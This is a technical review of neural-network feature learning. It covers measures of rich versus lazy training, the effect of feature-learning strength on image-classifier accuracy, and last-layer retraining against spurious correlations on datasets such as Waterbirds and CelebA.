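If the rescaled network's test error really did stay low, its features must have changed in a useful way that the single number did not reflect. With a fixed NTK, the network should have predicted about as badly as kernel regression does on this task.

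### Features of the last hidden layer

Another family of measures uses the kernel of the last hidden layer, which defines the similarity of two inputs as the dot product of their activations. The kernel's eigenfunctions split the layer's activity into uncorrelated features, ordered from strongest to weakest. Each feature accounts for some share of the network's output. The measure is the number of features, starting with the strongest, needed to account for more than 95 per cent of the output. If the shares are 0.60, 0.36 and 0.04, the number is two. A smaller number indicates stronger feature learning, because the network relies on fewer features to produce nearly all of its output.

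Göring and colleagues plotted the cumulative shares for a residual network on CIFAR-10 and a fully connected network on the staircase function. In both cases, the curves for true and shuffled labels were too similar to tell apart. This makes sense because the shares describe the network's own output, correct or not, and a network that has memorised random labels can also concentrate its output into a few strong features.

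They then repeated the calculation for the staircase function, using the true target instead of the network's output. The number of features needed to account for the target closely tracked the test error as the training set grew. The hidden layer thus did contain information about generalisation, but extracting it required knowing the true target.

### Feature dimensionality

The last measure comes from work by Nelson Elhage and colleagues in 2022 on superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. If W_i is the weight vector for feature i and Ŵ_i is the same vector scaled to length 1, the feature dimensionality is

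D_i = |W_i|² / [(Ŵ_i·W₁)² + (Ŵ_i·W₂)² + …]

The sum in the denominator runs over all features, including i itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a dimensionality of 1. Two features of equal length that point in opposite directions share one dimension, so each has a dimensionality of 1/2. A weak feature that overlaps with a strong one has a dimensionality close to zero. For example, a vector of length 0.1 at 60 degrees to a vector of length 1 has a dimensionality of 0.01/(0.01 + 0.25), or about 0.04.

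Göring and colleagues computed these values for networks with 2,000 units per layer trained on the staircase function. With 100 training examples, the distributions for true and shuffled labels looked alike. With 20,000 examples, the test loss was 0.0000002 for true labels and 6.4 for shuffled ones. The distributions also differed, but the paper gives conflicting descriptions of the difference.

According to the main text, the histograms show that true labels produced a sparse pattern in the first layer, with most values near zero and a few larger ones for the important features. This pattern faded in deeper layers and did not appear with shuffled labels. According to the histograms' caption, which refers to the final layer, the pattern was instead sparse for shuffled labels and diffuse for true labels. Both descriptions could be correct if they concern different layers. A plot in the appendix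 partly supports the main text, because the proportion of zero values rose in the first layer, but not in later ones, at about the training-set size where the feature learning gap opened.

The safest conclusion is that first-layer dimensionality may have separated true from shuffled labels in this experiment, and that a sparse pattern in the final layer doesn't predict test error. The main text gives two further reasons for caution: changing the output scale strongly affected the distribution, and a researcher who doesn't know the relevant features can't check whether they have the large values. Sample dimensionality, a similar measure for individual inputs, did not distinguish true from shuffled labels.

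### Sufficient evidence and necessary features

The published version of the paper has a stronger title, *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks*. The experiments support part of that claim. If a measure can take the same value with true and shuffled labels, that value is not sufficient evidence that a network generalises. Training accuracy is not sufficient evidence either, since it can reach 100 per cent in both cases.

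But the test can't show that useful features are unnecessary. On the staircase function, the feature learning gap shows that the network's success beyond 1,000 examples depended on features its initial NTK lacked. A measure of change can still give similar values for true and shuffled labels. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes how the kernel moves towards the target function in rich training. With shuffled labels, the target is the random assignment, so the kernel can move just as far without helping on new inputs.

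A measure could also fail this test and still be informative among networks trained on true labels, for instance when comparing learning rates. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) makes a similar point about neural collapse, a pattern in the last hidden layer described below. Neural collapse also appears with random labels, so its presence can't show that a network generalises, but the two could still be indirectly related. The paper suggests looking for such a relationship in how well the intermediate layers separate the classes.

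Measures of change also ignore how useful the features were before training. Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, trained recurrent networks with 300 units on decision tasks from neuroscience. They measured manifold capacity, which is higher when the classes remain linearly separable after projection onto fewer random directions. Networks whose initial weight matrices had low rank started with worse features and improved more during training than those with high-rank matrices, but both kinds finished with about the same capacity. Ranking the networks by how much they changed would not have shown which ended up with more separable classes.

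### Alignment with the target

The overlaps and alignments in earlier sections don't have this problem, because they compare the features with the correct answer rather than with the initial features. In the example with coloured balls and cubes, suppose colour determines the correct answer. Then the CKA between the final NTK and a table built from the correct labels is 1 for the network that kept colour and 0 for the one that kept shape, although their NTKs changed equally.

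*A simple mean field model of feature learning* shows how such a measure behaves on sparse parity as the training set grows. The overlap between the network's output and the true parity stayed at zero up to a critical number of examples, then rose abruptly as the test error fell. Only a few neurons were responsible for the rise. Almost none were aligned with the target with 100 examples, and only a few were strongly aligned with 1,000, while most still weren't aligned. Averaging how far all the neurons had moved could easily understate this change.

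That overlap is nearly a test score itself. If the output is exactly m times the target, the squared error is (1 − m)² times the target's variance, so measuring the overlap adds little to measuring the test error. Measuring the alignment of the hidden features can add more, since a network may have good features but a poor readout.

The comparison also has to use the true target on new inputs, because a network that has memorised shuffled labels can be perfectly aligned with those labels on its training set. Even on test inputs, alignment with the labels is an imperfect measure of usefulness. Chou and colleagues gave two-layer networks clouds of points that varied in how easy they were to separate before training, and the CKA between the hidden activations and the labels ranked these starting representations in the wrong order. One likely reason is that CKA is highest when the activations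 vary only with the label, whereas a linear readout can work well despite a good deal of other variation.

### Neural collapse and a low-rank measure

*Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning* (Nam, Fonseca and colleagues, ICLR 2026) deliberately separates how much features change from how useful they are. Its measure of rich training uses neither accuracy nor labels, so any relationship between richness and accuracy has to be found by experiment.

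It builds on neural collapse, a pattern that Vardan Papyan and colleagues described in 2020. It appears in the last hidden layer of a classifier when training continues after the training error has reached zero, and has four parts:

- The activations of all training examples in a class converge to a single point, the class mean.
- Measured from their common centre, the class means have equal lengths and equal angles between them. Three classes form an equilateral triangle, and with ten classes each pair is about 96 degrees apart.
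- The readout's weight vector for each class points in the same direction as that class's mean.
- The network assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean.

This structure uses very few dimensions. A last hidden layer with 512 units could represent up to 512 independent features, but a ten-class classifier needs only ten to produce its outputs. Rich training tends to leave only the features that the output needs, while lazy training keeps many others. Nam and colleagues quantify this with

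D_LR = 1 − CKA(hidden-layer kernel, ideal kernel)

The ideal kernel contains only the functions that the network currently outputs, all with equal strength. For ten classes, nine independent functions remain after centring. If the hidden layer contains exactly those nine with equal strength, D_LR is 0, the richest possible score. If it contains 36 equally strong features and the output uses nine of them, the CKA is √(9/36), so D_LR is 0.5.

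For a network that classifies a balanced training set perfectly, a score of 0 on that set implies the first two parts of neural collapse. The measure is more general, because it also works on test inputs, before training has finished, and for some tasks without classes. When Nam and colleagues trained an image classifier to output a digit as a single number, its last layer used only two features, one of them a constant. The calculation also takes little compute, because it uses only the activations before and after the readout, whereas the compute for comparing NTKs grows with the square of the total number of parameters.

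### When richness and accuracy agree

All the networks in this table reached at least 98 per cent training accuracy. MNIST is the set of handwritten digits used earlier, and CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Network and task | Condition | Test accuracy | D_LR (0 is richest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual network, CIFAR-10 | True labels | 95.0% | 0.031 |
| | 10% of labels shuffled | 66.1% | 0.042 |
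| | All labels shuffled | 9.5% | 0.034 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | All layers trained | 99.1% | 0.043 |
| | Only the readout trained | 96.8% | 0.51 |
| Transformer, modular division | Before grokking | 5.2% | 0.51 |
| | After grokking | 99.8% | 0.11 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | Without batch normalisation | 21.7% | 0.66 |
| | With batch normalisation | 72.0% | 0.073 |

The scores for true and fully shuffled labels differ by less than the variation between repeated runs. Training was equally rich in both cases, but what the network learned carried over to new photographs only when the labels were true. The readout-only network, by contrast, classified almost 97 per cent of new digits correctly even though its hidden features never changed.

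In the last two tasks, richness and accuracy rose together. The same was true when Nam and colleagues varied the learning rate of a residual network on CIFAR-100. The middle of three settings had both the lowest D_LR (0.025) and the highest test accuracy (78.3 per cent). These are correlations across a few training runs, so they don't establish that richness caused the higher accuracy. Batch normalisation, for example, also changes how easily a deep network trains.

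Rich training did much worse than lazy training in an experiment with altered MNIST images. The first ten pixels of each training image encoded the correct digit, while in the test images they encoded a random one. A fully trained network scored 0.009 on the richness measure, where lower means richer, and 10.0 per cent on the test, which is chance. A lazy network, with only its readout trained, scored 0.63 and 74.4 per cent. The rich network relied mainly on the ten pixels, and its ten strongest features were irrelevant to the digit in the test images. The same features would have worked if the pixels had still encoded the correct digit in those images.

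Nam and colleagues also constructed a case in which measures of change are misleading. They trained a network on MNIST with a negligible learning rate and strong weight decay. Its weights shrank, but it learned almost nothing, and training accuracy stayed at 10 per cent. The CKA between the last layer's initial and final kernels fell from 1.0 to 0.20, which would normally indicate a lot of feature learning. D_LR rose from 0.59 to 1.0, correctly indicating that the training had not been rich.

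Another experiment made training progressively lazier by dividing the target values by 0.2, 2 and 20. D_LR rose as expected, from 0.049 to 0.11 to 0.56. The similarity to the initial kernel was 0.068, 0.041 and 0.052 respectively, so it did not identify the laziest network.

D_LR does not compare the features with their state before training, however, so a low score alone doesn't show how far they moved. The readout-only networks, whose hidden features did not change, scored 0.5 to 0.6, which gives a rough baseline. The measure also assumes that the target's components are uncorrelated and equally strong, as they are in balanced classification but would not be in language data, where some words are far more common than others. Finally, the measure covers only the last hidden layer. Nam and colleagues did not report D_LR for earlier layers, where it is harder to interpret because the features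 pass through further non-linear layers before they reach the output. They plotted those layers' features instead, but found it difficult to tell rich from lazy training that way.

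## Image classifiers trained with weaker and stronger feature learning

Most comparisons between rich and lazy networks in the previous section also changed something else, such as the labels or the architecture. A more direct test varies only the strength of feature learning, which researchers can do by changing the output multiplier c introduced earlier. Training is rich when c is small and becomes lazy as c grows.

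### Why the learning rate has to change too

Atanasov, Meterez and colleagues (2024), in *The Optimization Landscape of SGD Across the Feature Learning Strength*, explain the effect with a network that has one weight w, repeated in each of its L layers. The output is (w^L − 1)/γ, where γ = 1/c is the feature-learning strength. The weight starts at 1, so the output starts at 0, and the target is 1. Training therefore has to bring w to (1 + γ)^(1/L). With two layers, this gives:

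| Strength γ | Final weight | Largest stable learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.005 | 0.00005 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 10.05 | 50 |

The weight hardly moves in the first row, which is lazy training, and grows tenfold in the last. The stable learning rate differs by a factor of a million between these rows, because dividing the output by a larger γ makes the output less sensitive to each change in the weight. Using one learning rate for all three networks would make some of them diverge or barely train, and a researcher could mistake this for an effect of feature learning.

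In general, the largest stable learning rate for a network with L layers is proportional to γ² when γ is small and to γ^(2/L) when γ is large. Atanasov and colleagues found the same pattern in real image classifiers. In deep networks, strong feature learning also takes longer. Even at the largest stable rate, the output needs roughly γ^(1 − 2/L) steps to change noticeably, so a five-layer network with γ = 1,000 needs about 60 times as many steps as one with γ = 1. Until then, the loss stays flat while the features align with the task.

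Yeom and colleagues use a simpler rule and divide the learning rate by c. This cancels the factor of c in the gradient, so the first steps move the weights equally far whatever the multiplier.

Changing the size of the starting weights can have exactly the same effect as changing the output multiplier c. In a ReLU network with L layers and no constant terms, multiplying every weight by α multiplies the output by α^L. Halving all the starting weights of a two-layer network is therefore equivalent to setting c = 1/4, if the learning rate follows the rule above. The equivalence fails with batch normalisation, which cancels changes in the scale of the weights before it, so the output multiplier is the more dependable control in modern image classifiers.

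### Accuracy peaks at an intermediate strength

Yeom and colleagues trained VGG19 and three residual networks, with 18, 34 and 50 layers, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They tried many combinations of multiplier and learning rate, ran each three times for 80 epochs, and kept only the combinations in which all three runs exceeded 99 per cent training accuracy.

The remaining networks had all fitted their training images almost perfectly, but their test accuracy varied widely and was highest at an intermediate multiplier for every architecture. In one network trained on CIFAR-100, the best test accuracy was 53.57 per cent at the default c = 1 and 59.76 per cent at c = 1/16. The result at c = 1 was already obtained with the best learning rate for that multiplier, so tuning the learning rate alone would not have gained the extra six points.

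These figures are the highest test accuracy reached during training, which can only be found by using the test set. Yeom and colleagues therefore repeated one experiment with a separate validation set to decide when to stop. Accuracy at a multiplier of 1/64 fell from 76.62 to 73.35 per cent, but the best multiplier stayed the same.

A bigger limitation is that the training used no data augmentation (random changes to the training images), weight decay or momentum. Even the better CIFAR-100 result is well below the 78 per cent that a residual network reached in Nam and colleagues' experiments. The six-point gain might shrink or disappear under more typical training.

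The benefit of tuning the multiplier also depended on the data. Yeom and colleagues varied the data's intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which the images can differ. They generated pictures of ten dog breeds with BigGAN, a network that turns a list of random numbers into an image, and set all but 32, 64 or 128 of those numbers to zero. Keeping more of the numbers made the pictures more varied and the task harder, while the training set stayed at 8,000 images. The gap in accuracy between the best setting and the others widened as the dimension rose. This may be partly because an easier task leaves less room for accuracy to vary.

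### Over-alignment with a noisy average

To explain the peak, Yeom and colleagues analysed two-layer ReLU networks that learn to separate two clouds of points. Each input is ys plus random noise, where y is the label (+1 or −1), s is a fixed direction of length 1, and the noise has standard deviation σ in every coordinate. When the starting weights are small, training has two phases:

1. The output is close to zero on every example, so all examples contribute almost equally to the gradient. A neuron that is active only on the positive examples therefore turns towards their average. The loss hardly changes.
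2. The outputs grow and the loss falls. The margin, which is how far the examples lie on the correct side of the boundary, increases. The neurons' directions change little, according to an approximate argument that simulations support.

Smaller starting weights make the first phase longer and the alignment tighter. The upper bound on the angle between a neuron and the class average shrinks with the square root of the starting scale, so making the starting weights 100 times smaller makes the bound ten times smaller.

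The average of a training sample includes some of the sample's noise. Suppose there are 100 dimensions, σ = 0.5 and 25 positive training examples. Averaging reduces the noise in each coordinate to 0.5/√25 = 0.1. Over the 99 coordinates perpendicular to s, the noise has a length of 0.1 × √99, or about 1. The sample average therefore contains about as much noise as signal and points about 45 degrees away from s.

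A classifier whose direction is at angle φ to s errs with probability Φ(−cos φ/σ), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z.

| Direction that the neurons align with | Angle to s | Error on new inputs |
|---|---|---|
| The true direction s | 0° | 2.3% |
| Average of 25 examples | 45° | 7.9% |
| Average of 2,500 examples | 6° | 2.3% |

Yeom and colleagues call this source of error over-alignment. With weaker feature learning, the neurons can end up anywhere in a wider cone around the sample average. That cone may contain s, but it also contains many worse directions, and the network may settle on one that fits the quirks of individual examples, which they call over-fitting. Their theorem bounds the total error by the sum of an over-alignment term and an over-fitting term. As the starting weights get larger, over-alignment falls and the bound on over-fitting rises,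 so an intermediate scale can minimise the sum. In a simulation with 50 examples in 128 dimensions, the actual error was also lowest at an intermediate scale.

#### The assumptions behind the theorem

The theorem assumes orthogonal separability, meaning any two training examples of the same class are less than 90 degrees apart and any two from different classes are more than 90 degrees apart. Photographs do not generally satisfy this, and neither does the example above, where the noise is large enough to put many pairs from the same class more than 90 degrees apart. With 50 examples in 100 dimensions, the condition would hold reliably only if σ were about 0.13 or lower. At that noise level, even a classifier aligned with the sample average would make fewer than one error in a billion, so over-alignment would still exist but would hardly affect accuracy. Yeom and colleagues dropped the condition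 in their simulation to make it more realistic.

The theorem also requires training to stop while the network's outputs are still fairly small, and it covers only training in infinitely small steps. Because it gives an upper bound on the error, it does not prove that the error itself is lowest at an intermediate strength.

The explanation also leaves open how weaker feature learning improves the classifier. In the example, the average of the 25 positive examples is the best possible estimate of s from those examples alone, so moving away from it in an arbitrary direction would usually make the classifier worse. The negative examples could supply the information needed for an improvement. Flipping their signs and averaging all 50 examples gives a direction 35 degrees from s and an error of 5.1 per cent. But the theorem treats the two classes' neurons separately, so it does not show that weaker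 feature learning finds this better direction. It explains why very strong feature learning is harmful more convincingly than it explains how a moderate strength avoids that harm.

### Tasks on which stronger feature learning helps

Earlier work had mostly favoured stronger feature learning. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) studied a linear predictor whose coefficients are differences of squared weights. Many sets of coefficients can fit a small dataset perfectly, and the scale of the initial weights determines which set training finds. Large initial weights lead to the set with the smallest sum of squares, and very small ones lead to the set with the smallest sum of absolute values.

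For example, suppose the data require only that 2β₁ + β₂ = 2. The first rule gives (0.8, 0.4) and the second gives (1, 0). If only one input matters, the second answer is much more likely to be right. With 1,000 inputs of which five matter, the rich solution needs on the order of 35 examples to predict well, and the lazy one on the order of 1,000.

Woodworth and colleagues also trained two-layer networks with 5,000 hidden units on MNIST, multiplying the usual starting weights by a different factor for each network. Every network reached 100 per cent training accuracy. The test error was about 1.4 per cent for factors up to 2 and about 2.4 per cent for factors of 50 or more, little better than the 2.7 per cent from training only the readout.

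They still recommended an intermediate scale, but to shorten training rather than to improve accuracy, since very small weights take a long time to grow. *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2025) describes this trade-off exactly for a similar model, in which a smaller starting scale improves predictions on sparse problems but slows the decline of the loss.

Atanasov and colleagues tested much stronger feature learning, with γ as high as 100,000, in convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers. They trained on new images at every step, for instance from a set of five million artificial images in the style of CIFAR-10. After they adjusted the learning rate, networks with large γ usually matched or beat those with γ = 1, although the gains levelled off. When training was too short, performance peaked at an intermediate γ, but this peak disappeared with more steps.

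### When sparse features overfit

A preference for few features is harmful if the target function is not made up of few features. *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks* analyses two-layer ReLU networks that learn smooth functions on a sphere. In the rich regime, the trained network behaves as if it had only about as many neurons as training examples. Each neuron adds a crease to the function, and a limited number of them approximates a smooth surface poorly. Lazy training builds the function from a continuous range of neurons, which gives a smoother result.

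The difference grows with the amount of data. For a sufficiently smooth target on the sphere in five dimensions, the theory predicts that ten times as many examples will reduce the squared error by a factor of about 300 with lazy training and 56 with rich training. For rough targets, the error falls at the same rate with both.

The paper argues that something similar happens with photographs. Slightly stretching or bending a picture rarely changes what it shows, so these deformations should have little effect on a good classifier's output. Fully connected networks made more errors on image benchmarks after rich training than after lazy training, and they were more sensitive to deformations relative to their sensitivity to random noise.

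In modern convolutional architectures, by contrast, feature learning makes networks less sensitive to deformations and more accurate. The paper leaves the reason open, since many of the best architectures are not stable under deformations before training. Its results therefore don't directly explain why accuracy fell at the highest feature-learning strengths in VGG19 and the residual networks.

### Reconciling the results

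The amount of data probably explains much of the disagreement between Yeom and colleagues and Atanasov and colleagues. A network that sees new images at every step has no fixed sample whose noise it could learn. In the two-cloud example, 2,500 examples are enough to make over-alignment negligible, and in theory the best starting scale tends to zero when data is abundant. Yeom and colleagues tested a version of this prediction in five-layer convolutional networks. Their theory limits the best multiplier to roughly 1/(n²h), where n is the number of training images and h is the width, so doubling the dataset should cut it to about a quarter. The measured values followed this scaling closely.

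Whether sparse features help also depends on the target function. They help when the target uses only five of 1,000 inputs, for example, but hurt when it is a smooth function on a sphere. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise finds that whether an intermediate regime generalises best depends on the task.

The stopping rule is a third difference. Woodworth and colleagues trained until the networks fitted their data, while Atanasov and colleagues used a fixed number of steps, which puts slow, strongly feature-learning networks at a disadvantage unless the number is large. Progress may also be uneven. *The Accuracy Well* (2026) describes classifiers with very small starting weights whose training accuracy rises quickly, drops sharply and recovers only much later, so a comparison at one fixed step could fall between the drop and the recovery.

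Slow training is less likely to explain the peak that Yeom and colleagues found, because they required near-perfect training accuracy and report that test accuracy reached its maximum within the 80 epochs. Their results are therefore good evidence that very strong feature learning can reduce accuracy when the dataset is fixed, at least without augmentation or weight decay.

### The geometry of the classes

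Strength is a single number, but networks can improve their features in different ways. Chou and colleagues describe these using the cloud of last-layer activations that each class produces. A cloud's radius is its spread relative to the distance of its centre from the origin, and its dimension is the number of directions in which it varies. These are effective values, which depend mostly on the points that make the classes hard to separate. Manifold capacity, the measure of class separability from the previous section, is approximately

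capacity ≈ (1 + 1/radius²) / dimension

A network whose clouds have radius 1 and dimension 10 has a capacity of 0.2. Either halving the radius or reducing the dimension to 4 would raise the capacity to 0.5, so networks with equal capacity can have different geometry. This happened in the recurrent networks from the previous section, where those that started with low-rank weights finished with larger radii and lower dimensions than the others.

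The strategy also changed with feature-learning strength. In two-layer networks trained on artificial clouds of points, moving from lazy to moderately rich training reduced both radius and dimension. At higher strengths, the dimension kept falling but the radius grew again. Capacity rose with strength throughout. Chou and colleagues also proved that capacity and test accuracy both increase with step size in a simplified model trained with one gradient step.

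Chou and colleagues then trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 at a range of feature-learning strengths. Test accuracy kept improving as feature learning became stronger, on both ordinary and corrupted images. Yeom and colleagues instead found a peak on the same dataset. The two groups used different training settings and scales of strength, so the peak may lie outside the range that Chou and colleagues covered.

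Accuracy did peak when Chou and colleagues tested the same features on different classes. They froze each network after training on CIFAR-10 and trained a new linear readout to recognise the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The readout's accuracy rose as feature learning became stronger, then dropped sharply at a strength about ten times higher. In VGG-11, the clouds for the new classes spread out, and in a residual network their dimension increased. The strongest feature learning produced features that suited the original ten classes but made other classes harder to tell apart.

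## Birds and backgrounds: features that are present but not relied on

On modular addition, a refitted readout could give correct answers thousands of steps before the network's own readout did. In image classification, a similar gap can remain at the end of training because the network's readout depends partly on something other than the target feature. As with the coloured star in the plane and truck images, this dependence may show up only on data where that other thing and the target feature no longer occur together.

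### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Researchers often study this problem with Waterbirds, a dataset from *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). Each image is a photograph of a bird pasted onto a photograph of a place, and the network has to decide whether the bird is a landbird or a waterbird. The bird type is the target feature. The background is a spurious feature, meaning that it usually agrees with the label in the training data but does not determine it. The training set contains 4,795 images:

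| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that used only the background would be right on 95 per cent of these images, and on 95 per cent of new images with the same mix. It would be wrong about every landbird over water and every waterbird over land, but its average accuracy would still be high because those two groups make up only 5 per cent of the data. Its worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four groups, would be zero.

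Small differences between high scores on Waterbirds mean little, because the labels contain errors. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), three species labelled as waterbirds are landbirds.

### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, took a 50-layer residual network already trained to classify ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, and trained it further on Waterbirds. They then refitted the readout on validation images in which all four groups were equally common. The smallest groups in the validation set have 133 images, so each refit used 133 from each group, or 532 in total. The final readout averaged ten such refits, with a penalty that let it drop irrelevant features.

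Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9 to 92.9 per cent. Average accuracy, weighted by the training proportions, fell from 98.1 to 94.2 per cent, because the background is a useful clue when it agrees with the bird 95 per cent of the time. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair and only 1 per cent of the training images showed blond men, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9 to 88.3 per cent. For a language model that classified comments by toxicity, it rose from 55.6 to 70.1 per cent.

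*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) uses the same kind of refit to compare training methods. One is group DRO, which concentrates on whichever group has the highest loss and needs a group label for every training image.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds, own readout | Waterbirds, refit | CelebA, own readout | CelebA, refit |
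|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.9% | 91.1% | 44.0% | 89.4% |
| Group DRO, stopped early | 90.7% | 89.9% | 90.6% | 91.1% |

Group DRO's large advantage almost disappeared after the refit, so it had come mainly from a better readout rather than better hidden features. On CelebA, training without weight decay led to the lowest worst-group accuracy of any setting tested with the original readout, but the highest after the refit.

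The choice of network affected the features more. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks on each of these datasets, and those with higher average accuracy generally had higher worst-group accuracy after the refit. The highest worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 97.2 per cent, from ConvNeXt, a large convolutional network pretrained on a bigger version of ImageNet. Vision transformers followed the same trend as convolutional networks.

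### What the original readout was using

A successful refit, like a successful probe, shows that the hidden features encode the bird type, but not that the original readout used it. To test whether the readout did, Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, without refitting anything.

| Backgrounds that agree with the bird in training | Worst group, ordinary test images | Worst group, grey backgrounds |
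|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The original readout classified birds well when no background contradicted them, so it was already using the target feature. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's output on a full image was close to the sum of its outputs on the bird alone and the background alone. If a bird contributes 2 points towards "waterbird" and a land background contributes 3 towards "landbird", the network misclassifies the image but classifies the same bird correctly on a grey background. On Waterbirds, "not relied on" therefore means that the readout uses the bird, but the background can outweigh it.

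The result was similar when they reversed the task and had networks classify the background. Worst-group accuracy was 77.4 per cent with birds in the picture and 93.1 per cent without them, so these networks aren't simply biased toward backgrounds.

Giving the background a lot of weight is reasonable for the training data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tested whether refitting helps in itself or only because the refit data are more balanced. They separately varied the ratio of minority to majority images in the training and refit data from 0.05 to 1. Neural collapse, which they had first suspected of distorting the original readout, did not occur within the usual length of training. Refitting gave significant gains only when the refit data were more balanced than the training data, so the evidence that the background is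 unreliable has to come from the refit data.

Hill and colleagues also found that a refit at a given ratio scored about as well as a whole network trained at that ratio, so balancing the data for the hidden layers added little. Because their image experiments used the same 50-layer architecture as the 2022 work, they confirm the earlier result more than they extend it to newer vision models.

Deng, Lin and Yang (2026), in *BiasFlow*, ran the test in reverse by refitting the readout of a group DRO network to the original unbalanced CelebA data. Worst-group accuracy fell from 86.3 per cent to 40.7 per cent, close to the 40.0 per cent for features from ordinary training. A probe could also predict the person's gender, the spurious feature, from the network's features with 92.5 per cent accuracy. Gender was therefore still present in the features, although the original readout's high worst-group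 accuracy suggests that it relied little on gender.

### Did training on the task produce the feature?

The networks above had seen over a million photographs, many of them of birds, before they saw Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues separated the two stages of training:

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds, own readout | Waterbirds, refit | CelebA, own readout | CelebA, refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
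| ImageNet, then the task | 74.9% | 92.9% | 46.9% | 88.3% |
| The task only | 6.9% | 53.9% | 39.8% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet only | – | 88.7% | – | 73.1% |

Most of the accuracy that the refit recovered on Waterbirds came from ImageNet training. The refit scored 88.7 per cent using features that had never been trained on Waterbirds, but only 53.9 per cent, barely above chance, using features trained only on Waterbirds. Izmailov and colleagues found that training on Waterbirds contributed even less in a ConvNeXt network, where the refit scored 94.0 per cent before that training and 94.3 per cent after. They advise against using Waterbirds as a main measure of feature learning.

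CelebA gives better evidence of learning. Training on the task raised the refit score from 73.1 to 88.3 per cent, and a network without ImageNet training reached 85.0 per cent. Waterbirds may be too small for a network to learn about birds from scratch, whereas CelebA has over 160,000 training images. The gain was larger for BERT, a language model that Izmailov and colleagues trained to judge whether one sentence contradicts another. Its refit score rose from 37.4 to 73.8 per cent with training on the task.

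The refit data alone could not have taught the network the feature. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained every layer from scratch on the balanced validation images, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 35.6 per cent. But their comparison does not include a refit of a network with random weights, which would show how much of the 85.0 per cent on CelebA depended on any training before the refit.

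This matters especially for simple images. In one experiment, a small network learned to classify coloured digits whose colour always matched the label in training. Its worst-group accuracy was 0 per cent, and a refit raised it to 77.3 per cent. Random features could plausibly account for much of this gain, so it doesn't necessarily show that the network had learned a hidden shape feature. The MNIST network in an earlier section classified almost 97 per cent of digits correctly with hidden layers that had never been trained, although the tasks and networks differ, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

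Kirichenko and colleagues ran a stricter control on images made of two halves. The top half showed a 0 or a 1, which was the spurious feature. The bottom half determined the label and showed one of a harder pair of digits in one dataset, a coat or a dress in another, and a car or a truck in a third. They trained a network on the top halves alone, then refitted its readout to classify the bottom halves. It scored 92.5 per cent on the digits, 92.1 per cent on the clothes and 61.4 per cent on the vehicles, although its original training had not rewarded learning about any of them.

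When the halves agreed in 95 or 99 per cent of the training images, refits of networks trained on whole images beat the control on all three tasks, so these networks had learned something about the target feature. With perfect agreement, the refit was clearly better than the control only for digits, where it scored 99 per cent. For clothes and vehicles it did about as well as the control, so its score on clothes, though in the nineties, was not evidence that the network had learned the target feature.

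### When the target feature is missing

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, give a calculation that helps explain why perfect agreement is so much harder. Suppose that the spurious feature agrees with the label on a fraction p of the training examples, and that the network already predicts from it with matching confidence. On the examples where they agree, it gives the correct label a probability of p, so an error of 1 − p remains. On the others, the remaining error is p. The average error left to drive learning is 2p(1 − p), compared with 1/2 if the spurious feature were uninformative. The gradient towards the target feature therefore shrinks by a factor of

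4p(1 − p)

This is 0.19 when p = 0.95 and 0.04 when p = 0.99. It is zero when p = 1, because the spurious feature then leaves no errors to correct. In Qiu and colleagues' experiments, which used fresh examples throughout, networks still learned the target feature perfectly at p = 0.99, but slowly.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that a network can rely on a spurious feature instead of the target feature for a whole training run. The label is the exclusive-or of two input coordinates, and a third coordinate agrees with it on nearly every example. In a two-layer ReLU network, the weight on the third coordinate grows exponentially at first. The network soon classifies most examples confidently, which leaves little gradient for learning from the other two coordinates. After about as many examples as the network would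 need to learn exclusive-or without the third coordinate, its accuracy approaches 100 per cent on the majority of examples, where the third coordinate matches the label, and 0 per cent on the minority, where it doesn't.

The proof requires the minority's share to shrink towards zero as the input dimension grows. When the share is fixed, LaBonte and Muthukumar found preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns both features. They did not refit the readout, so the theorem shows that the target direction stays weak in the weights but does not rule out that a refit could recover something from it.

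A feature can also be present but too noisy to use. *Freeze then Train* (2022) analyses a case in which the target feature predicts the label less precisely than the spurious one. Ordinary training then gives the target feature a small weight in the hidden layer. The refit has to scale it up, which also scales up what remains of the spurious feature. The resulting error can be many times the lowest achievable error.

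ImageNet classifiers, which tend to rely on an object's texture more than its shape, are a less extreme example. On images where the two conflict, Kirichenko and colleagues' network followed the shape 21.4 per cent of the time. Refitting only its readout on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0 per cent, whereas a network trained entirely on such images reached 81.4 per cent. The frozen features apparently contained much less usable information about shape than full training can produce.

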